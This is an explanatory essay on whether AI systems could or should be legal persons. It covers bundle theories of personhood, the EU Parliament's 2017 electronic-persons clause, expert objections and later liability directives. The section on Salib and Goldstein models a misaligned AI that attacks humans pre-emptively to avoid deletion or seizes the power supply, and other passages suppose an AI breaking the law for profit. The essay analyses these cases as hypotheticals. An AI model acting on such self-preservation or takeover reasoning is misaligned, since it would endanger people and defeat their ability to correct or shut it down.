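# Legal personhood for AI systems: what legal scholars and lawmakers have argued and enacted

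## What is a legal person, and could an AI system be one?

In law, a person is any entity that the legal system treats as a holder of rights, duties or both. The term has never meant quite the same as "human being". A newborn child is a legal person. She can own a house, adults can make contracts in her name, and a guardian can sue for her if someone injures her, although she understands none of this and has no legal responsibility for what she does. A limited company is also a legal person. It has no body or feelings, but it can own buildings, owe money and appear in court. Lawyers call the child a natural person and the company an artificial person. Some humans have lacked the status of legal person. The law of the American South before the Civil War treated enslaved people as property, and the English doctrine of coverture largely merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's.

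Scholars have discussed whether an AI system could be a legal person since the early 1980s, and in the past decade lawmakers have proposed both granting the status and forbidding it. Some supporters want to settle who pays when an AI system causes damage or breaks a contract. Others think that an AI system might one day be sentient, meaning that it would have experiences that feel good or bad, and would then deserve protection for its own sake. A parliament could address either concern without the other, and the resulting statutes would be very different.

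### The orthodox view and its critics

The usual definition of a legal person goes back to the American scholar John Chipman Gray, who wrote in 1909 that a person is a subject of legal rights and duties, and that having either is enough. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) still describes this as the predominant definition. Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, named it the orthodox view and wrote a book against it, *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019).

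*Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) compares several definitions of a legal person. Under the loosest, having one right or one duty is enough. A stricter definition requires both. A New York court relied on it in 2014 when it refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person, but applied consistently, it also excludes newborn children. Lawyers in continental Europe tend to speak of a capacity for rights. *Beyond Dualism(s)* (Folková, 2024) gives the example of the Czech Civil Code, which defines personhood in those terms. The jurist Hans Kelsen went further and held that the person is the set of rights and duties itself, not the human who has them.

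On the orthodox view, a legislature makes an AI system a legal person by granting it a single enforceable right or imposing a single duty on it. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales have defended a similar view, that personhood depends only on a competent authority's decision and not on anything about the AI itself. Kurki replies by asking whether a parliament could confer personhood on a particular sip of coffee he once took. If it could not, there are limits on what a legislature can make a legal person, and someone has to work out what they are.

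His larger complaint is that the definition yields the wrong list of persons. Whether it does depends on what a right is, and philosophers of law have two main theories. According to the interest theory, an entity holds a right when somebody else's duty serves its interests. A law against beating dogs serves the dog's interest in not suffering, so the dog has a right and, on the loosest version of the orthodox view, is already a legal person. Hardly any lawyer believes that, and American courts have repeatedly declined to recognize even chimpanzees and elephants as legal persons. The rival will theory reserves rights for those who can enforce or waive another's duty, which excludes newborns as well as dogs.

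Slavery raises the same problem. Southern states prosecuted enslaved people for crimes, and enslaved defendants could appeal their convictions. They therefore had duties and, on either theory, at least one right, but the law still classed them as property. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), which Liebman cites, Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" who could be punished under a statute against stealing mail, even though the law treated her as property when her owner's interests were at stake.

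None of this refutes the orthodox view outright. A defender can say that dogs are legal persons in a very minimal sense, or can follow the legal scholar Raffael Fasel and narrow the definition to holders of fundamental rights. But the first reply leaves the definition with little content, because we could know that a robot was a "person" in that sense without knowing whether it could own anything, go to court or object to being switched off.

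### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki's bundle theory replaces the single test with a list of separate elements, called the incidents of legal personhood. It treats personhood the way lawyers already treat ownership, as a cluster of rights and duties that usually occur together but can be separated.

An infant can have all the passive incidents, because their holder doesn't have to do anything. Some determine what others owe her. Other people must respect her life, liberty and body, and nobody can own her. She can own property and benefit from special rights, which arise from particular dealings such as a contract. The rest of the incidents give her remedies. She has standing, so a representative can bring a case in her name. The law treats an injury to her as a harm that calls for compensation, and she can be the victim of a crime.

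The active incidents presuppose an ability to act and some grasp of legal rules. Kurki lists two. The first, legal competence, is the power to manage one's own rights and duties, for instance by signing a contract or deciding to sue. The second, which he calls onerous legal personhood, is liability, the duty to answer for a crime or compensate for harm. An adult of sound mind normally has both, and an infant has neither.

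No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood, so personhood comes in degrees. An enslaved defendant had liability but few other incidents. An outlaw in medieval England had lost his rights, but nobody could own him, so he was neither a person nor a thing. Kurki sets no minimum number of incidents. According to Folková, he answers that the incidents belong together because they function together in society, which explains why they are grouped but leaves the boundary of personhood unclear.

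He does limit who can hold each kind of incident. The passive incidents rest on claim-rights, which are rights that match a duty owed to the holder. He argues that one can normally owe a duty only to a being of ultimate value, one that matters for its own sake. By this he means sentient beings (nearly all humans after birth, foetuses in the last trimester, and most vertebrates). Groups of people can also hold claim-rights through their shared projects, so companies qualify, but rivers and idols do not, whatever a statute declares. The active incidents instead require the capacity to act, which an AI might have even if it feels nothing.

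Folková objects that Kurki's account of ultimate value adds a moral judgement, and a Western and individualist one, to what is otherwise an analysis of legal concepts. That seems right, and Kurki grants that the criteria are partly ethical. The objection is a serious one for his treatment of rivers, but it matters less for an AI that would qualify as a legal person through its capacity to act.

### What each kind of personhood would ask of an AI

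*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki 2019), the book's sixth chapter, applies this framework to machines. Kurki says he wants to structure the debate over whether AIs should be legal persons rather than join it. He assumes AI systems that can act like a human being in the respects that matter legally, and he sorts the debate into three contexts: ultimate value, responsibility and commerce.

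In the ultimate-value context, people ask whether an AI matters for its own sake. If it did, others could owe it duties, and it could hold passive incidents of legal personhood without any active ones, as an infant does. Kurki leaves the moral question open and works out what would follow. If household robots seemed to feel pain and a legislature passed a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty, the act would make them legal persons under the orthodox view. On Kurki's account, they would have roughly the legal status animals have now, with one or two rights, and would still be property. They would probably qualify as persons if nobody could own them and the law protected them so broadly that trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

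Current AI systems may not meet this condition. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, especially as frontier systems come to work in swarms. Swarms also complicate Kurki's example, which involves one robot with one body. If a thousand copies of a model share a task, it is hard to say which would hold the right to stay switched on.

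In the responsibility context, by contrast, the threat of a sanction must be able to change what the AI does, and if the sanction is compensation, the AI must own something to pay with. Kurki doubts that developers can avoid this issue by building AIs that cannot break the law. A programmer may refuse to build them that way, and an AI whose goal is wealth might then weigh the fine for insider trading against the profit. Some breaches also do good. In his example, a small hotel breaks its contract with a family of four by moving them across the road, at a discount, to make room for a party of twelve, and everybody gains. An AI could also get the law wrong.

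The sanctions he mentions are fines and, for an AI without money, disabling it. The threat of being disabled could deter an AI that does not fear death, as long as it has a goal it could not reach once disabled. He responds to the objection that the law should pursue the programmer instead by arguing that programmers often cannot predict what a learning system will do, and that the law can hold them responsible as well. He concludes that punishing an AI makes sense as deterrence, but he does not say that anyone should do it. Even that claim depends on his assumption about what these systems are like, because a sanction cannot deter an AI that never takes it into account.

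Most of Kurki's chapter is about commerce, where an AI would need to be able to own property and to make and benefit from contracts. It would not need to understand a contract consciously, as long as its trading partners could rely on it to adjust its conduct to the terms. Legal writers usually offer three options: the AI is a tool, a representative or a person. Kurki thinks this conflates two variables. Separateness is how far the AI's assets and debts are distinct from its owner's. Independency is how far it can make binding decisions that nobody else can veto or cancel. For example, a teenager's savings may be entirely separate from her father's even though he can stop her from spending them.

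A bank's trading software scores zero on both counts, since every trade is the bank's own. If the bank treated the software as its representative, the bank could sometimes escape a trade that fell outside the software's authority. The bank might also set up a subsidiary and let the software run it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already permits this, through an agreement that the company will take whatever actions an algorithm determines. Kurki compares the result to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could use to do business. The fund capped the master's liability, and the master could take it back at any time. An AI on those terms is no more a legal person than the slave was, and the subsidiary is an extension of its owner.

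In a further step of Bayern's scheme, the founder withdraws and leaves a company with no members under the AI's permanent control. Kurki does not claim that American law allows this, but he accepts that the AI would be a legal person if the scheme worked. This raises a puzzle, because an AI without ultimate value should not be able to hold claim-rights. He solves it by treating the AI as the administrator of a project that humans have set. For example, a property tycoon whom nobody will deal with funds a company, AI Inc., to promote business in a certain district, and then withdraws from it. Elisabeth signs a contract with AI Inc. under which she owes $5,000. She does not owe it to the tycoon, and the company has no shareholders, so AI Inc. is the only sensible creditor.

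Kurki thinks that if a programming error turned such a company against everyone's interests, including its founder's, it would remain a legal person for as long as the legal system honoured its contracts, but that honouring them would probably be a moral error. He adds that commercial personhood implies nothing about ultimate value, and that many of these questions would need to be reconsidered if AIs were sentient.

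### Later revisions, and a German variant

Kurki's 2023 book adds a third variable, independency of responsibility, meaning whether blame for a harm stops at the AI or passes to an owner or programmer. An AI might then sign binding contracts by itself while a human is responsible for any damage it does. The book also proposes a partial compromise with the orthodox view, in which any holder of rights or duties can count as a "legal subject" while "legal person" stays reserved for those with a substantial set of rights or duties.

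A Virginia statute gives delivery robots on the pavement the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian. Gunkel reads this as a real grant of rights, but Kurki points out that Virginia's code also refers to the rights of bicycles. The legislators were plausibly just applying the pedestrian rules to robots without writing them out again. And if a driver destroyed one of the robots, the driver would presumably compensate its owner rather than the robot.

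Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, applies the bundle theory to partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), a device from German civil law that gives an entity only the capacities that particular rules specify. German law has used it for the unborn and for companies not yet registered. The proposal she examines would give AI systems only the capacities they need as "sophisticated servants". Lawmakers would justify each capacity as they added it, whereas a grant of full personhood would force them to justify every exception. Mocanu concludes that this makes sense only if personhood is some kind of cluster, and that partial legal capacity amounts to a smaller bundle. A graded status can also be used to take rights away. Mocanu acknowledges that a distorted form of partial legal capacity served to disenfranchise German Jews.

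She objects that Kurki's boundary for personhood looks arbitrary if no single incident makes the difference between a bundle and something less. She prefers a gradient, where the kind of incident counts as well as the number, and where the incidents an AI gets depend on its function. She calls this a sketch, and it does not draw the missing line either. A legislature writing an AI statute could perhaps manage without that line, because the statute would list the capacities. But a judge would need it to decide whether an older law about "any person" covered an AI, which was the question in *Amy*.

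### A purchasing agent with its own fund

Suppose a furniture maker sets up an AI agent to buy timber and puts €200,000 into a fund in the agent's name. A hypothetical statute lets the agent own the fund, sign contracts and appear in court over its purchases. Sellers can claim against the fund but not against the furniture maker. The furniture maker owns the software and may close the fund at any time.

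| Incident | Does the agent hold it? |
|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and body | No. The furniture maker may delete it. |
| Benefit of special rights | Yes. Sellers owe it timber. |
| Owning property | Yes, the fund and what it buys. |
| Immunity from ownership | No. |
| Standing in court | Yes, over its purchases. |
| Compensation for harm | In part. Losses to the fund count; damage to the software is the furniture maker's loss. |
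| Victim status in criminal law | No. The statute leaves criminal law alone. |
| Legal competence | Yes, for buying timber. |
| Liability | In part. It owes contract debts up to the value of the fund, and has no criminal liability. |

Under the orthodox view, the agent is a legal person from its first order, when it acquires a right to the timber and a duty to pay. It also qualifies under the stricter version, which requires both a right and a duty. Kelsen would have said that the person is the set of rights and duties attached to the fund. Partial legal capacity describes the arrangement most neatly, because it treats the agent as a legal subject only for the purpose of buying timber. Kurki would see the arrangement as a *peculium*. The agent has several incidents of legal personhood, but it is an extension of the furniture maker, who owns it and can end the arrangement at any time. If the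 maker permanently gave up the fund and the software and nobody else took them over, Kurki's reasoning about Bayern's company would make the agent a legal person, though only a commercial one. Little in the table would change except the row on ownership.

None of this depends on whether the agent feels anything. Calling the agent a legal person also doesn't settle who bears the loss when its money runs out. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank takes up this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Such entities cost almost nothing to create, so the furniture maker could split its buying among a hundred agents with €2,000 each, leaving very little for a seller with a large claim to collect. Many agents would also run on the same model, so one defect could cause losses across all of them at once. Under current liability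 rules, the model's developer would bear only a small fraction of the harm.

### The position at the end of 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have made an AI system a legal person. The supposed exception is Sophia, a humanoid robot built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted Sophia citizenship, but the grant remains undocumented, and it is unclear what legal effect it could have had. Kurki found no evidence of any legal effect and regards the grant as a marketing stunt.

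Idaho and Utah have since ruled out AI personhood by statute, but Argentina may go the other way. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to create a corporate category for businesses that AI operates, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill had not become law by 27 September, when a report by the news agency EFE in ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), described it as giving AI legal personality. Experts quoted in the report called it a leap into the void without precedent anywhere.

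That description is probably an overstatement. The bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. Under Kurki's scheme, the company would be the legal person and the AI would be its manager. The promoter would have greater liability than a Roman slave owner, whose liability was limited to the *peculium*.

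## What did the European Parliament propose in 2017, and why did experts object?

The best-known proposal to make machines legal persons came from the European Parliament in 2017. Parliament listed it as one of several ways to compensate people injured by robots, and the proposal did not depend on whether a robot could have moral status. More than 150 experts still signed a letter opposing it, and the EU has since addressed damage caused by AI in other ways.

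### From draft report to resolution

Mady Delvaux, a socialist member of the European Parliament (MEP) from Luxembourg, wrote the original text for the legal affairs committee, *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016), dated 31 May 2016. It suggested that the most sophisticated robots could become electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", as quoted in ITPro's *Should working robots be considered "electronic persons"?*. Fortune (2016) reported that it also proposed a register linking each smart robot to a fund for its liabilities. Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, a German engineering industry association, said that a legal framework with electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, and that it would be bureaucratic and hold robotics back. Some news coverage overstated the proposal. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots?*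 (2016) pointed out that it was a draft report, not a bill, and that any decision was years away.

The committee approved the report on 12 January 2017, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, and the full Parliament adopted it on 16 February. By then MEPs had proposed 926 amendments, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The plenary rejected the report's idea of a universal basic income, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, and Delvaux complained on Twitter that a right-wing coalition had refused an open debate. The clause on electronic persons survived in a milder form, which dropped "specific rights" for robots and kept only their responsibility for damage.

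The resolution passed comfortably, but accounts of the final vote differ. Agence Europe gave 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, and so did the press text that Deccan Chronicle's *Robots and artificial intelligence* reproduced. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its database of procedures, the Legislative Observatory, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. The first figures are more likely to be right because they appeared in reports from the time, although those reports may all go back to one press release.

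### What paragraph 59(f) says

The European Parliament's adopted text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation on robots and AI. Under paragraph 59, the Commission's impact assessment, carried out before it proposes legislation, should "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". The paragraph lists six examples.

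Item (a) would require producers or owners of certain robots to buy insurance, as car owners do. Items (b) to (d) deal with a compensation fund, including whether there should be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund, or jointly took out insurance, could have their liability limited in return. Under (e), a public register would show which fund covered a given robot and who contributed to it.

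Item (f) is a long-term option, a "specific legal status" for robots. It would make the most advanced autonomous robots, and perhaps others, "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that this status might also apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. Under paragraph 56, however, a human rather than a robot had to remain responsible "at the present stage". The more a robot could learn and the longer its training, the more responsibility its trainer should bear.

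Parliament's 2017 proposals did not have the force of law. The Commission normally has the sole right to propose EU legislation. Parliament can only request a proposal, and the Commission may refuse as long as it gives reasons.

Parliament argued that new rules were needed because a robot that learns from its own experience will behave in ways nobody foresaw. Existing law works where a victim can trace the harm to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it. Parliament reasoned that if the robot decides for itself, the victim could not use the traditional rules to identify who has to pay. But in the same resolution, Parliament acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners and users can be strictly liable (liable without fault) for what a robot does. Strict liability does not require anyone to have foreseen the harm, so a victim can still have someone to sue when the robot's behavior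 was unpredictable.

### A robot injures a bystander

Suppose a delivery robot that learns from its journeys knocks down a pedestrian, Marta. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to €80,000. The manufacturer and the company operating the robot both deny doing anything wrong.

In 2017, Marta's claim against the manufacturer would have come under the EU's 1985 product liability directive. She would have to prove the damage, a defect in the robot and a causal link between them, but not negligence. If she did, the manufacturer would owe her the full €80,000 unless it could show that the defect probably did not exist when it put the robot on the market, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences suit a case where the robot learned dangerous behaviour while in use. If either succeeded, Marta would have to show that the operator was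 careless, or find a national rule that made the operator strictly liable. Otherwise, she would bear the loss herself.

With compulsory insurance, the insurer pays the €80,000, or a compensation fund does if the operator has let the policy lapse. Everyone who pays premiums or contributes to the fund shares the cost. This closes the gap only if Marta can claim without first proving which human was at fault. Parliament recognized this problem, noting that motor insurance covers drivers' failures, whereas robot insurance would have to cover every party who might be responsible.

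If the robot is an electronic person, Marta sues the robot, and it can pay only if it has money. Supporters of the idea suggested compulsory insurance financed by the robot's earnings (Delcker, 2018, *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*). In paragraph 52, Parliament asked that no future law restrict damages for personal injury just because a non-human agent caused it, so Marta could claim the full €80,000. But if this robot had no insurance and a fund of €50,000, she would receive only €50,000 from it. Whether she could recover the other €30,000 would depend on whether the manufacturer and operator were still liable alongside the robot, which Parliament left open.

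Humans or their companies pay in all three cases, because the robot's money is money they put in or would otherwise have kept. Personhood would spare Marta from working out whom to sue, but so would a right to claim directly against the insurer, which needs no new kind of person. *Do robots have rights?*, by the law firm CMS, calls the idea of an electronic person bizarre at first sight but says it rests on practical considerations and might make sense for insurance. Even so, it is hard to see what personhood would give Marta that an insurance scheme could not.

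The case for personhood is better in contract law. Parliament observed that the traditional rules fit badly when machines choose their trading partners, negotiate terms and conclude contracts. But its proposal was poorly designed for such machines, because its suggested characteristics of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support". The software agent that bought timber in the previous section would probably not have qualified.

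### The open letter

Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois and sat on the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's research agency, organized the opposition. She feared that the Commission might include legal personality for robots in the first AI strategy it was drafting. Her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (Nevejans, 2018), described the resolution as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots". This overstated what Parliament had voted for. In April 2018, Delcker reported 156 signatories from 14 countries. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), in which a legal scholar explains the decision to sign.

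UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* contains the full text. The signatories wanted European rules on robotics but objected to paragraph 59(f) on technical, legal and ethical grounds.

The signatories' technical argument was that the proposal wrongly assumes that nobody could prove liability for damage by self-learning robots. They blamed this assumption on an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", in the English wording quoted by Gizmodo Australia, and on ideas taken from science fiction and sensational press announcements. This was a fair description of robots in 2018, but it was only a reason to wait, and it has become less persuasive as AI systems have become more capable. The point about liability has held up better. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who did not sign, told Gizmodo Australia that cats make autonomous decisions too,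 and we don't hold the cat legally responsible. The law can make whoever keeps an unpredictable animal or machine pay for the damage it causes, however intelligent it becomes.

Parliament's definition of a robot's autonomy was also weak. It described autonomy as the ability to make and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence". The RENFORCE Blog author asks how this could be true of a machine that somebody had to build, and whether even the Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation, "takes decisions" when it follows its rules. A court would have to answer such questions before it could tell which robots were electronic persons.

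The signatories then considered three existing models for the status and rejected each of them.

A robot with the legal status of a natural person would have human rights, such as rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, and the signatories held that this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called the argument circular because it says that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. If the worry is that robots' rights could conflict with ours, he added, the same is true of all rights. A more basic problem with the objection is that Parliament had not proposed this status. Its text gave robots a duty to pay for damage and no list of rights. Having one legal capacity also does not entail having the others. Under partial legal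 capacity, the German device described earlier, lawmakers would need no special reason to deny worker protection to a robot, as Oxford Law Blogs (2019) points out.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who was open to robot personhood in principle, gave a better reason not to model robots' legal status on that of humans. He said that manufacturers can mass-produce robots, so anyone considering giving them something like the vote should be very careful.

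The signatories argued that a robot's legal status could not be modeled on a company's, because a company has humans behind it "to represent and direct it" and a robot does not. This fits poorly with the robots in the resolution, which would have owners and a public list of the people who paid into their funds. Delvaux told Delcker that a robot would always remain a machine with a human backing it. Shawn Bayern's scheme for a company without members, described in the previous section, also casts doubt on whether a company needs humans.

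In a trust, a trustee holds and manages assets for somebody else's benefit. The signatories objected that trusts are extremely complex, would not solve the question of liability, and would still need a human trustee in the last resort. The complexity objection is weak, because Parliament's other options, with their registers and funds, are also complex. The trustee objection seems at first to contradict the signatories' objection to the company model, which they rejected because a robot has no human behind it.

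Together, however, the two objections make a reasonable dilemma. If no human acts for the robot, nobody can manage its money or answer a lawsuit for it. If a human does, the law could make that human liable instead. Defenders of electronic personhood would have to show that a separate fund has a benefit that the human's own liability lacks, such as guaranteeing that money is available if the operator goes bankrupt, though compulsory insurance could provide the same guarantee.

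The signatories concluded that legal personality would be inappropriate under any model, but they had examined only three. Parliament had asked about a "specific" status, which could have been a new one carrying a single duty. The signatories' arguments show that lawmakers should not copy an existing status wholesale, but largely do not address a purpose-built one.

"By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers," Nevejans told Delcker. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who signed the letter, called Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". This objection attracted the most attention, though it is not in the letter. Delcker reported that some manufacturers supported the idea, but the VDMA had opposed it in 2016. Personhood would have freed manufacturers from responsibility only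 if the robot's liability replaced theirs instead of adding to it, and Parliament left that question open in Marta's case.

### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux replied in a press release on 13 April 2018 that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study what a legal status would imply. Hansens reports in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she accused the experts of having read only part of her report. She preferred a risk-based approach, in which the person best placed to prevent a risk is responsible for it. She told Delcker that she was unsure whether electronic personality was a good idea, that Parliament might reject it, and that she had mainly wanted to start a public debate.

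She was right about the text. The signatories still had some reason for concern, because listing an option in a formal request for legislation makes it more respectable, and the Commission was about to publish its strategy. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, the legal scholar Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to grant robots legal personality. The most likely basis was the EU's power to harmonize laws for the single market, but the RENFORCE Blog author thought it would be difficult to build an entirely new civil law regime on that.

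### What the EU did instead

The Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. It promised guidance on how the 1985 directive applied to new technology and a report on gaps in the liability rules, but it did not propose legal personality.

In November 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission found that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes, because existing persons could and should answer for the harm these systems cause. The group reasoned that an electronic person would need its own assets, which would in effect cap liability, and that victims would try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the machine. It recommended strict liability for those who operate risky technology in public places. It also recommended that a business using an autonomous system in place of a human assistant be liable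 for the system as it would be for the assistant.

Parliament changed course on 20 October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability, it declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. In a second resolution that day, on intellectual property, it called legal personality for AI inappropriate and warned that it could weaken human creators' incentives.

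The Commission did not adopt Parliament's scheme. In September 2022 it proposed two directives that kept liability with humans and companies. The first became the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it addresses much of Marta's difficulty for robots that reach the market after that date. A court must consider the robot's ability to keep learning after sale when it assesses whether the robot was defective. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise while it still controls the robot, such as through software updates. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Marta shows that the defect or link is likely.

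The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over somebody's fault, such as an operator's carelessness. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. In CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), civil society groups urged the Commission to start work on new rules at once and asked for a fairer and simpler path to compensation. Without the directive, Marta's claim against the operator still depends largely on the law of the country where the robot knocked her down.

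## Do corporations, animals and rivers offer a precedent?

The EU left liability for AI with humans and companies. Companies are themselves non-human legal persons, and people who favour personhood for AI often cite them as a precedent. Some also cite New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017, or the campaigns to win the same status for animals in American courts. These comparisons support different conclusions. In *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021) point out that an animal would benefit from personality quite differently from a river, and that each candidate needs its own study.

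### Corporations and the AI trustee

Corporations are legal persons because the status is useful. It lets investors pool their money in a single entity that owns the firm's assets, keeps those assets separate from the investors' own, and gives creditors one debtor that outlasts any manager. The status doesn't depend on whether a corporation can feel anything. According to Novelli and colleagues, organisations have legal personality because they advance human interests, and they rely on human representatives to think for them.

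Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) tested whether the same reasoning could cover a computer program. In his scenario, a program starts by helping a human trustee run many simple trusts. It buys shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax returns. It then becomes a better investor than the human, so people who set up trusts begin to insist that the trustee follow its advice. Eventually someone names the program itself as trustee, to avoid the human's fee and the risk of theft.

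Corporations can already be trustees, so a trustee need not be human. But a trustee who mismanages the money has to compensate the beneficiaries, and the program Solum imagines as a trustee has no money. He answers that it could buy insurance, perhaps for less than a human would pay. Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program, but Solum replies that a program incapable of stealing does not need to be deterred. This works for the simple program he imagined, but he concedes that a more capable AI might commit crimes on its own initiative, such as trading on inside information.

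A trustee also needs judgement. Suppose a trust's terms require the trustee to buy Imperial Russian government bonds, and a revolution makes them worthless. A program that only followed the terms might keep buying them at bargain prices. Trustees must also be fair to beneficiaries with competing needs and decide when to settle a lawsuit. Solum found no separate category in American law for trustees who handle only simple trusts, so an AI would have to be competent at all of these tasks. Current AI systems could probably recognize a worthless bond, so this objection has weakened more since 1992 than the one about responsibility.

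A human could stand by to take over the hard decisions. Solum disagrees with those who would call this human the real trustee. If the AI runs thousands of trusts and hands over only a few, it is odd to say that the trustee of the others was someone who never dealt with them.

Solum is more cautious about constitutional rights. American corporations have freedom of speech, and the state must compensate them if it takes their property. But he suggests that a corporation may only be a placeholder for the rights of its shareholders, who lose money when the state takes its property. An AI without shareholders would have nobody to stand in for. The corporate precedent therefore supports giving an AI whatever powers are useful to humans, but not protecting an AI for its own sake.

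### Trading with a misaligned AI

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that giving AIs some of the rights that corporations have could help prevent a catastrophic conflict with humans.

They model the conflict as a game between humans and a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals that humans do not want it to have. The AI can plan strategically and might win a fight, but it could not be sure of that. Under current law, its developer owns it and may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would help. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

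| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it does nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though both would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The threat of punishment would not change the AI's choice, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

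Whether a right not to be deleted would bring peace depends on the exact payoffs. Salib and Goldstein suppose that, with this right in place, humans would exploit the AI instead of destroying it, leaving the AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by attacking, so there would be peace. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

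Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. Without enforceable contracts, whoever performs first risks getting nothing, so neither side performs and each ends up with 1. If a court can make the defaulting party pay, both perform and each gets 3. A successful attack yields 5,000 but ends the game, whereas the two sides can go on trading, and after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001.

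The AI would need property rights too, because a contract is worthless to a party whose earnings anyone may confiscate. It would also need the right to sue in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, because humans' offers would be closer to threats if they could destroy the AI without legal consequences.

Even with contract rights, an AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking (a payoff of 1,000) than by trading (0), and the same is true for humans. The game now has two stable outcomes, war and trade, and the players need some reason to trust each other to reach trade, the better one. Salib and Goldstein think law could help by giving everyone a shared expectation.

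The figure of 5,001 also assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as a trade today. They say that dropping this assumption would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than the gain from a successful attack.

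Humans must also have something to sell, and here Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, because it has more valuable uses for the chips. If energy were scarce instead, keeping humans alive would use up what the AI needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

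Their proposal is also narrower than its title suggests. They would deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves, because doing so could quickly change the balance of power. They would also deny them extensive privacy, because it could hide new capabilities. They make no firm recommendation about political rights.

### The empty shell

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant recommended the opposite in 2017, in response to the European Parliament. They accept that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, but they worry that someone could run a risky business through a robot, leaving victims with a claim against a legal person that owned nothing. A 2016 article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, had suggested that a corporation-like limit on the liability of designers, manufacturers and owners might help unlock AI's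 potential, but Bryson and her co-authors see that limit as the danger.

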